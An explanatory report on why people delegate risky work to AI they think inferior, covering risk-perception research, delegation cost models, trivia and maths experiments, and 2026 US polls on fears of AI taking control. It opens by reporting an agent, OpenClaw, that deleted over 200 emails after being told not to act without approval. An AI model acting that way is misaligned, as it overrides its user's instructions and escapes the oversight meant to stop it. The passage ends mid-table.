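# Why people knowingly accept risk from AI systems they regard as inferior, and what the public believes about AI taking control

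## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) often give it work, access to their accounts or a say in their decisions. Some do so even though they think the system is less capable than they are and know it could do damage. Research on why they do this comes from psychology, computer science and the study of risk, and seldom covers the whole question. This question is related to what the public believes about AI taking control, because a person who regards AI as inferior may also conclude that it poses no threat.

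In February 2026 an AI agent deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making powerful AI systems act as people intend. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had tested the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, on an unimportant inbox for weeks and came to trust it because it handled small tasks well. She then connected it to her real inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted messages anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone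 and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", as quoted under the headline of 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

As a precaution, she had removed every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to "be proactive", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She suspected that the size of her real inbox had caused the failure. A long-running agent can hold only a limited amount of text in view, and when that space fills up, the software compresses earlier material, which engineers call context compaction. An instruction from early in the session can be lost at that point. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, classes the event as an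 incident because the agent ignored a critical safety rule that its user had set.

There is nothing strange in handing work to someone less able. Managers do it with trainees every day. The puzzle lies in a combination of beliefs and conduct, and a full case of it meets three conditions:

1. The person believes that the system is inferior to them.
2. The person knows that using it carries a risk.
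3. The person exposes themselves to that risk anyway.

The question concerns people who believe an AI system is inferior, know it poses a risk, and expose themselves to that risk anyway. If they don't believe it is inferior, they are simply deferring to a better performer, as a passenger does to a pilot. If they don't know about the risk, their exposure is accidental, and if they aren't exposed, they only hold an opinion about the system.

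Yue certainly exposed herself to risk. She probably knew it, since people do not tell an agent to wait for approval, and remove its instructions to act on its own initiative, unless they suspect that it might act too soon. Weeks of good results may have lowered her estimate of the danger, though. It is less clear whether she thought the agent inferior. Her order to wait suggests that she trusted her own judgement of her emails more than the agent's, but in her quoted remarks she describes what the agent did, not how capable she thought it was. One of the conditions therefore has to be inferred even from a specialist's first-hand account, and most studies leave at least as much open.

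### What "inferior" can mean

A system can be worse than a person at a particular task and still do harm. Yue could surely have sorted her own mail better than OpenClaw did. The agent's poor judgement started the damage, and its speed and access to the mailbox determined how far the damage went.

A system may also have less general intelligence than a person, meaning it can handle a narrower range of problems. Software that reads financial news and recommends trades may be useless for anything else. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that if several systems misread the same market information in the same way, they could set off a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices. In this hypothetical example, the software would not need to understand the world beyond the market.

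An AI system can also be inferior in status. An assistant has no authority of its own and works for someone who does. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A large language model (LLM), a type of AI system that produces text in answer to a request, had invented them. The model had no standing in court, but its inventions reached the judge because the lawyers, who did have standing, filed them.

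A system can be inferior to a person in one of these senses and not in another. Most people would concede that a calculator beats them at arithmetic but would not call it intelligent. A survey question about whether AI is smarter than people measures beliefs about general intelligence, while an experiment in which participants predict their own score and the system's measures beliefs about a particular task, so neither result can substitute for the other. Perceived inferiority means a person's belief that a system is less capable than they are, at one task or in general, whether or not the belief is true. The term excludes status, because a person can give orders to a system they think is brilliant.

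### Who knows of the risk and who bears it

Knowing acceptance means exposing oneself to a risk one is aware of. Ibrahim and colleagues say the lawyers included the invented citations unknowingly, which would mean their case does not fit this definition.

Much of the research on misplaced dependence on AI deals with people like those lawyers. Its central term is overreliance, which means relying on a system when its output is wrong or when doing the work oneself would have been better. Ibrahim and colleagues compare definitions from several disciplines and find that they agree overreliance is typically unintentional. They also searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for cases in which people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Three language models labelled the reports, and a report counted only when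 all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. These criteria cover both users who never thought of checking and users who saw the danger and went ahead, so the count captures only exposure, one of the three conditions, and doesn't show how common knowing acceptance is.

Awareness also comes in degrees. Yue evidently knew that an agent might act without permission, but she seems not to have foreseen that a large mailbox could make it lose track of her instruction. A workable threshold is that the person knows harm of roughly this kind could happen. Almost no cases would qualify if the person also had to know the mechanism or the probability, and nearly all would if a vague unease about technology were enough.

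A firm or a state can accept a risk on behalf of others. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that introduces AI diagnosis without adequate procedures for verifying it. The managers may know of the risk, but the patients bear it, and their exposure is not evidence of what they believe. In such cases the three conditions no longer all apply to the same person, so an explanation has to cover incentives and authority as well as psychology.

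AI dominance means that AI systems control people and decide important outcomes that people used to decide. Politicians and journalists also use "dominance" for one country's lead in AI, which is a different subject. An AI system can cause harm without being dominant. For example, OpenClaw ignored an instruction and deleted some emails, but Yue could still intervene at her computer.

### What earlier research found about accepted risk

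Long before AI agents existed, engineers and psychologists asked why people accept some dangers and object to others. The study of risk perception, or how people judge hazards, grew out of that question. One of its starting points was engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 claim that people tolerate far greater risks when they take them on voluntarily.

Starr inferred this from statistics. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that trial and error had led society to a nearly optimal balance between risk and benefit, so accident records would show what people find acceptable. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit for several activities and drew one curve for voluntary activities, such as skiing, and another for involuntary ones, such as using electric power. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public accepts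 voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that acceptable risk (R) grows roughly with the cube of the benefit (B), or R ∝ B³.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data and got different results. The voluntary activities followed R ∝ B^1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. Without it, the other three gave roughly R ∝ B^6. With those exponents, the factor of 1,000 cannot be constant, because the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk shrinks as the benefit grows and falls to one where the curves cross. Otway and Cohen considered any such ratio speculative, although they accepted that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure play an important part. The direction of Starr's claim therefore has better support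 than its size. His data are also limited for this question, because accident records show exposure but not what people knew or believed at the time.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from smoking and skiing to vaccinations and nuclear power. Some scored the items for risk and others for benefit. All then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They also rated every item on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded its risk was. The answers did not fit well with the idea of a near-optimal balance between risk and benefit. As Katherine Fox-Glassman and Weber report in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), the respondents wanted more safety in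 50% of their judgements and found the present level right in only 40%.

Voluntariness also lost its status as a special factor in explaining which risks people accept. Slovic and colleagues point out that people who rate a hazard as voluntary also tend to rate it as controllable and well known. Part of what looked like a preference for voluntary risks may therefore be a preference for familiar risks that people think they can control.

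The ratings overlapped so much that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, captured most of the differences between hazards. In Slovic's later formulation, dread combines a lack of control, fatal or catastrophic consequences and a gut feeling of fear. Unfamiliarity, which researchers usually label "unknown risk", combines effects that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the more laypeople want it strictly regulated. Unfamiliarity is less closely linked to what they want done. Experts' judgements of risk, by contrast, mostly follow expected deaths per year.

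Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 US residents. The same two dimensions appeared and accounted for 84% of the variance in the ratings, but voluntariness and control were now strongly connected with dread, unlike in the original. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items, yet on average judged that risk roughly acceptable at its current level. They judged smoking, also near the top for risk, in much the same way. Across the list, higher perceived risk no longer went with a significantly stronger wish for safety. However, the sample was small, and calling a risk to society acceptable on a questionnaire is different from taking it oneself. The study measured known risk, in the form of perceived risk, but not personal exposure or perceived inferiority.

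None of the 30 items was an AI system, so placing one on the two dimensions is conjecture. An email agent that users choose to install, and believe they can switch off, would presumably score low on dread even though it is new. An AI takeover would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. If so, the same person could accept the agent and fear the takeover without contradicting themselves.

### Delegation, reliance, trust and oversight

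Delegation means having a system do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. Reliance means acting on a system's output. A doctor who follows an AI diagnosis relies on the system but has not delegated the treatment to it. The distinction is less clear with an agent because it can carry out its own suggestions.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of what another will do. They note that reliance does not always match trust, because people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or explore what the system can do. A person may therefore use an agent they consider careless, which is the behaviour this report tries to explain. For the same reason, researchers cannot infer trust from reliance alone, or assume that people who report distrust in a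 survey avoid using the system.

Oversight means checking what a system does and being able to correct or stop it. Yue could watch the deletions on her phone but could not stop them from there, so she had no oversight of the agent until she reached her computer. Her rule that the agent must ask first was also meant as oversight, but it worked only as long as the agent followed it.

### Candidate reasons

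Several reasons could lead a person to accept a risk from a system they think inferior, and more than one may be at work in the same decision:

- saved effort, where the person could do the work better but would rather not spend the time
- confidence in one's own supervision, where the person expects to notice a mistake and stop it before it does much harm
- deference, where the person gives way to the system's answer on a particular occasion despite a low opinion of it in general
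- habit, where a run of uneventful use leads the person to check less
- shifted responsibility, where the person expects the blame or the harm to fall on someone else
- competition, where a person or firm fears losing ground to others who use the system

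## What the public believes about AI's ability and about AI taking control

These reasons matter only for people who regard AI as inferior, and surveys suggest that such people are a minority.

### How many people think AI is inferior

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a single figure, but the margin for the gap between two answers is roughly 6 points here, so it is unclear whether "better" or "worse" is the more common view. Well under half of US adult citizens think AI is worse than the average person.

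Respondents' views of AI's ability depended on the task. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI does better than people and 18% said it does worse. The split was 33% to 28% for complex reasoning and 25% to 37% for creativity. Whether people are accepting risk from an AI they regard as inferior therefore depends on how they rate it at the task they hand over.

The average person is a vague standard, and YouGov also used more specific ones. Respondents who thought AI better than a toddler outnumbered those who thought it worse by 45 points, while for college professors the split was 30% to 29%. Respondents also compared AI with 14 individuals, most of them well known. Party loyalty clearly influenced some of these answers. For example, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and Democrats were more likely to say so than Republicans. But one of the 14 was "you", and more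 respondents rated AI above themselves than below.

That comparison comes closest to measuring perceived inferiority. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports an earlier survey that included it. From 21 to 23 January 2025, a year and a half before, pollsters questioned 500 US adults who had used a large language model. The question was "Do you think the LLMs you use are", with answers ranging from a lot smarter to a lot less smart "than you are". Of the respondents, 49% chose smarter, including 26% who chose a lot smarter. Another 18% thought the models were about as smart as themselves, 20% thought they were less smart, and 14% did not know. The margin of error was 5.1 points.

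Elon's figures cover only users, who may think more highly of AI than other people do. In YouGov's poll, people who said they use AI a lot were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans on facts, on reasoning and on creativity. People who admire AI may use it more, or using it may raise their opinion of it, and a single survey cannot show which.

People also rated AI above themselves on a concrete task. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues recruited 203 US workers in January 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another agent had. The researchers told some workers that this agent was an AI system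 and others that it was a person. They paid bonuses for accurate estimates of the other agent's score, which gave workers a reason to answer honestly.

A third of the workers never saw any scores, so their estimates show what people expected beforehand. On average, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they would themselves, and the other person only 0.8 more. Workers who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still expected a highly accurate AI to get about 0.6 more questions right than a highly accurate person, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate on each topic.

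People expect AI to do well at trivia because it tests factual recall, the area where YouGov's respondents rated AI highest. The workers could not use the AI's answers and had nothing to lose by trusting it, so the experiment measured perceived ability but not known risk or exposure. Elon's survey also measured perceived ability, and all its respondents were users, which loosely meets the condition of exposure.

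### How people judge what an AI system can do

People usually have to guess how good an AI system is from a few of its successes and failures. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge AI as they would another person, assuming that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection.

Projection makes some mistakes look much worse than others. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes an easy task 95% of the time and a hard task 50% of the time. A weak agent passes the easy task 60% of the time and the hard task 10% of the time. If the agent fails the easy task, the probability that it is strong drops from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. If it fails the hard task, the probability drops only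 to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90), or about 36%. Passing the hard task raises the probability to 83%, while passing the easy task raises it only to 61%.

This reasoning works for judging people because someone who cannot do simple sums is unlikely to be good at algebra. It misleads when an AI system's errors follow a different pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the people who took the same test, but it did worse than people on the problems that people found easy. Across all the problems, whether ChatGPT answered correctly was not correlated with how many people got the problem wrong.

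The researchers then paid participants to predict performance on these problems. One group of 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and another group of 911 predicted ChatGPT's. Expected success fell as problems became harder for humans, with a slope of −0.65 for the person and −0.32 for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected human difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than a person, but still far more than it did, since ChatGPT's true slope was close to zero. When participants then saw how the person or ChatGPT did on another problem, a failure lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

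A further experiment showed how such beliefs affect delegation. Participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times, earning a small bonus whenever their pick solved the problem. Half the problems were easy for humans, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for humans, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each type, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both types when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". In the human-like AI group, 55% of participants found the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group. These groups had 59 and 58 members, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

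Dreyfuss and Raux also tested real use with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Half saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. The strange mistakes lowered participants' beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80% more than the plausible ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen plausible ones.

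A low opinion of AI may therefore depend as much on how odd its mistakes look as on how often it makes them. Someone who has watched a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may call it stupid and underestimate what it can do on other tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and newer systems fail on different tasks, but the finding is about how people draw conclusions and does not depend on one model's score.

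In the delegation experiment, participants had no reason to choose an agent they thought worse. They did none of the mathematics themselves, so giving a problem to the AI saved them no more effort than giving it to a human, and a wrong choice cost them only a small bonus. If people use a system they have a low opinion of in ordinary life, the reason must be something this experiment lacked.

### How many people fear losing control

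Beliefs about an AI takeover are harder to determine than beliefs about ability because pollsters ask about different things. Fox News asked voters about AI taking control of humans. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), written for the US magazine The Argument, reported how many thought AI likely to cause human extinction. Politico commissioned the research firm Public First to ask about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) report the results.

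Two more polls followed at the end of September. The release for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures on how concerned people are about human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC institute, asked what the government should prioritise.

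| Poll | Dates and respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February to 2 March 2026; 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned; 47% not very or not at all |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
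| Politico/Public First (The Blaze; Landymore) | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults, online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain; 20% significant; 26% moderate; 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned; 35% somewhat; 14% not so concerned; 11% not at all |
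| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24 to 28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

Of these five, only Fox News asked directly about concern that AI will take control, an outcome close to AI dominance. Extinction is a different outcome, since AI systems could decide important matters without killing anyone. AP-NORC's figure measures what people want the government to do, and people can want AI kept under control without expecting it to escape.

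Elon's 2025 survey asked for something closer to a forecast. About half the sample, 261 language model users, rated how likely the models were to "be controlled by human beings and responsive to human needs" in the next decade, and 55% said likely and 26% unlikely. The same people also rated whether the models would "surpass human intelligence in the most important ways", and 53% said likely. Since the two "likely" figures add up to 108%, at least 8% of this group must have expected both, which shows that a person can believe AI will surpass humans without believing it will take over. None of these pollsters reported whether people who think AI is inferior worry less about control.

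Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose people while 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ordering from a September poll, although most of its respondents also worried about AI acting on its own. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters who had to choose leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control as the greater worry. A forced choice ranks two worries without measuring how strong either is, so someone could rank autonomous AI second and still be very worried about it.

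### What wording and sampling do to these figures

People can worry about something they think is very unlikely, as a homeowner may worry about a fire because the loss would be so great. Someone who gives human extinction from AI a 5% chance could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that it is unlikely. This may be a large part of why 73% expressed concern in Quinnipiac's poll and only 27% called extinction likely in The Argument's. Of the two figures, only the 27% measures what people expect to happen.

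People can also worry about AI without treating it as a political priority. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain calculates that 25% of voters think extinction likely but leave AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of the 27% who think it likely. Perhaps they think politicians can't do anything about it, or they feel rising prices more directly. They may also not have thought much about extinction before being asked, in which case the 27% overstates how many people hold a settled belief that could guide their behaviour.

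The two polls also used different response scales. Fox News's reported answers were extremely, very, not very and not at all concerned, so a mildly worried voter had to choose "very" or "not very". Quinnipiac offered "somewhat concerned", which 35% chose. The polls therefore don't reliably show whether alarm has changed since March. Comparing Fox's 52% with the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned would suggest that alarm fell, while comparing it with the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned would suggest that it rose. The later poll also followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents, so the effects of wording and events are mixed together.

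Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. Landymore describes 17% of Politico's respondents as almost certain that AI "could" wipe out humanity, while The Blaze reports them as believing that it "will almost certainly" do so, which is a much stronger belief. The middle answers are also imprecise, since one person may use "moderate" risk to mean 5% and another 50%.

Respondents may not have the same technology in mind. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults in which 29% named chatbots as the first technology they think of when they hear "AI". Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. A truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also brought up *The Terminator* when talking about AI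 and human control. He and someone thinking of a homework chatbot would probably picture different events when a pollster mentions AI taking control.

Sampling is another source of error. Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. For an opt-in sample, they use a panel of volunteers and adjust the results to match the population on traits such as age, race and education. This adjustment cannot correct for unmeasured traits. People who enjoy online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could affect their views on AI in particular. YouGov's margin of 4 points does not cover that kind of error. AP-NORC and Pew use probability panels, and Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file.

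In practice the wording of a question can matter at least as much as the sample. Three 2026 surveys give very different pictures of how many Americans use AI:

- Pew, with a probability panel, found in February that 51% do not use AI chatbots.
- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports from an opt-in sample in July that 72% have used at least one major AI tool.
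- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), again from a probability panel, shows that in June and July only 21% had not used or interacted with AI in the past month.

Annenberg found even more AI users than Rutgers without using an opt-in sample, so Rutgers's opt-in sample may not be why it found so many more than Pew. Annenberg asked about using "or interacting with" AI, which covers far more than opening a chatbot and can include reading a search result.

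Polls on the speed of AI development are easier to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who hold that view at 63%, and AP-NORC found 64% seven months later. The other answers differ more. In Pew's poll, 19% were content with the pace, 2% found it too slow and 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's, 27% were content and 8% found it too slow, so its three answers add up to 99%. People who were unsure probably chose one of those two answers because AP-NORC gave them no easy way to say so. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. About three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer to a similar YouGov question, so the overall figure was several points lower. Small differences between polls about AI therefore mean little.

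All these surveys cover the United States alone, and opinion elsewhere may be different.

### People who worry and use AI anyway

Many people use AI even though they worry about it. The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Half of respondents described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of those who use it every day. By then, the share who had ever used a major AI tool had risen to 72%, from 50% in November 2024.

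However, people who worry about AI do not necessarily think their own use of it is dangerous. They may worry about unemployment or faked videos and see no harm in asking a chatbot for a recipe. They knowingly accept a risk only if their use exposes them to roughly the kind of harm they have in mind. Annenberg's results on privacy come closer to showing knowing acceptance. Its researchers asked 1,320 adults what effect AI will have on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. Among heavy users, who use AI many times a month or almost every day, 69% expected a negative effect, compared with 68% of people who had not used it in the past month.

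Heavy users were more hopeful than non-users about AI in general. Only 29% of them expected it to have a negative effect on the country as a whole, compared with 54% of non-users. Yet they were just as pessimistic about privacy, and they still used AI often. Using AI commonly means giving it personal information, so this is reasonable evidence that they expose themselves to a risk they know about, although the privacy question was not about their own data. Annenberg's report does not cover whether these users think AI is inferior.

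Some people take on this risk because they have to use AI at work. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires it. An employee in that position may know the risk and accept it mainly because refusing would be worse for them.

People are much stricter about AI's role in decisions that others make about them. Fewer than one in ten Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement. More respondents would let AI assist if a human made the final decision (34% for hiring and 26% for parole).

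Wanting a human in charge is not evidence that people think AI is worse at the job, since many want human oversight even when asked to assume that AI is better. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than humans. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Those who chose the combination may want someone to answer for a mistake, or may expect two readers to catch more errors than one.

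Frequent use also seems to raise people's confidence more than their knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of all respondents and 82% of daily users said they understand the basics of how AI works. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents as a whole got 48% right and daily users 49%, about what guessing would produce if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only options. Daily users may therefore feel well informed about risks they do not understand, so their worry alone is not evidence that they know what could go wrong.

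Elon University's survey gives a rough estimate of how many people could be knowingly accepting risk from AI they regard as inferior. In early 2025, 52% of US adults used language models, and 20% of those users thought the models less smart than themselves, which is about one adult in ten. In half the sample, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model, so some users knew about this risk from experience. The published totals do not show whether they were the same people who thought the models less smart. The estimate is also out of date and leaves out anyone who thinks AI smarter overall but worse at the particular task they give it. Including them could make the group considerably larger.

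## Handing work to a weaker system to save effort

People may have good reason to give an AI system a task they think they could do better themselves, because their time is limited. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to show why a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. Each side does best to take on the work for which it gives up the least.

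Suppose that in an hour a manager can answer 12 emails or write 3 pages of a report, while her assistant can answer 6 emails or write half a page. The manager is better at both jobs, but she gives up a quarter of a page of writing for every email she answers, while the assistant gives up only a twelfth. Say they have two hours each and 12 emails to answer. If the manager spends one hour on the emails and one hour writing, while the assistant writes for both hours, they finish four pages in total. If the assistant spends both hours on the emails instead, the manager can write six pages.

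An AI system has hardly any other work to give up, so the case for handing it a task can be even stronger than with a human assistant. However, the example leaves out mistakes, and a full comparison has to include how often each party makes them and how much damage they do.

### When the weaker system is the cheaper choice

A simple way to include mistakes is to add their expected cost to the time spent:

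total cost = time spent + (probability of an error × cost of an error, E)

If one minute of the person's time counts as 1 unit, E is in minutes, and an error with E = 60 is as bad as losing an hour. The table uses invented figures for a task that a person can do alone, hand to an AI system without checking, or hand over and then check. When checking, the person catches 40% of the AI's errors, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 6%. The 10 minutes include fixing the errors they catch.

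| Way of working | Time | Errors | Total cost if E = 100 | If E = 1,000 | If E = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30 | 5% | 35 | 80 | 280 |
| AI, unchecked | 2 | 10% | 12 | 102 | 502 |
| AI, checked | 10 | 6% | 16 | 70 | 310 |

Checking the AI's work takes 8 minutes longer than leaving it unchecked and lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points, so it is worth doing when 0.04 × E is more than 8, or when E is above 200 minutes. Working alone takes 20 minutes longer than checked delegation and lowers the error rate by only 1 more point, so it is worth doing when 0.01 × E is more than 20, or when E is above 2,000 minutes. Unchecked delegation is therefore the best choice when E is below 200 minutes, checked delegation when E is between 200 and 2,000, and working alone when E is above 2,000.

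An error with E = 200 causes a little over three hours of trouble. If an error would be less serious than that, the person does best to hand over the task unchecked, even though the AI gets it wrong twice as often as they would. They can do this knowing the AI is worse and expecting some mistakes, which would meet all three conditions of the puzzle without being irrational. The same person should behave differently when the stakes rise. A clumsy sentence in a private note causes a few minutes of trouble, while an invented citation in a court brief could cause a lawyer far more than 2,000 minutes of it.

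The upper threshold depends heavily on how many of the AI's errors the person catches. If they caught half, the error rate would be 5%, the same as when they work alone, and delegating with checks would be better than working alone however serious an error was. People who overrate their ability to catch errors will therefore delegate some tasks that they should do themselves.

### The same choice in a formal model

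Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this choice more generally. In their model, a worker chooses the probability d of giving a task to an AI system and the effort to put into checking its output. Write H for the worker's chance of success when working alone, A for the AI's chance, and c for the probability that checking catches an AI error. More effort raises c, but by less and less. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task from scratch. The overall chance of success is

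p = (1 − d)H + dA + d(1 − A)cH

The terms stand for success by the worker alone, success by the AI, and success by the worker after catching an error. If the worker gains G from success and loses L from failure, their payoff is

Gp − L(1 − p) − cost = G − [cost + (1 − p)(G + L)]

The expression in brackets is the cost formula from the worked example, with G + L in place of E, so a worker who maximises this payoff minimises the same total cost. Corrections add more to that cost in the model than in the example, though, because the worker has to redo the whole task and may get it wrong again.

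In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, while G is 8 and L is 6. Delegating without checking therefore raises the expected loss from errors by 0.10 × (8 + 6) = 1.4. Using the AI is free, so unchecked delegation beats working alone whenever the task would require more than 1.4 units of the worker's effort. People who are slow at the task and bad at checking delegate without checking. Good checkers tend to delegate and check the result, and people who are fast at the task but bad at checking do it themselves.

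In the model, a better AI system can also lead to worse work. Suppose a worker cannot catch AI errors, values the effort of doing a task at 1, and loses 14 if the task fails. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she works alone and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the expected added loss from delegating falls to 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. This is less than the effort she saves, so she delegates, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. She is better off, but her employer, who loses more from a failure in this example, is worse off. The change is sudden because delegating only part of the time is never a worker's best choice in the basic model. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate part of the time, but the general pattern stays the same.

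Workers can also be mistaken about how accurate the AI is. Suppose the same worker believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true figure is still 65%. She delegates as before, but now she is worse off too, because she loses 1.4 from the extra errors and saves only 1 in effort. If she instead believes the AI succeeds 60% of the time, she will not delegate unchecked unless that saves her more than 2.1 in effort. She then avoids some harmful delegation but also misses some that would have helped her. In this model, a low opinion of the AI always counts against delegation, and people hand work to an AI they consider inferior only when the effort saved outweighs the loss they expect from its extra errors.

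Lack of time can lead workers to hand tasks to the AI, just as a good opinion of it can. In one extension, workers have limited time and attention. Some who would otherwise avoid the AI can no longer do the task themselves, and if they are also bad at checking the AI's work, they hand the task over and leave the result unchecked.

This shows that knowingly accepting the risk can be rational, but not how often it is. The basic model assumes that workers know the AI's accuracy and their own, so perceived inferiority and known risk are assumed rather than measured. Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of chest X-rays. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all 14 conditions. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. According to the fitted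 model, this clinician should work without the AI. The recorded time per case was also longer with the AI, and it becomes shorter only after the researchers subtract an estimate of the time spent on the software's interface.

### Whether AI saves as much as people expect

If people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them, they will delegate too much. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 2,691 participants. They used 24 tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a brief article. People could do any of them alone in under five minutes. The AI was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

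In one of the experiments, 600 people made predictions about the tasks, including how much time and mental effort they would take with and without help. The researchers separately recruited a sample of 1,001 people, randomly assigned them to work alone or with the chatbot, and had them do the tasks. The two samples had 307 people in common. Participants rated mental effort on a 7-point scale.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
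|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
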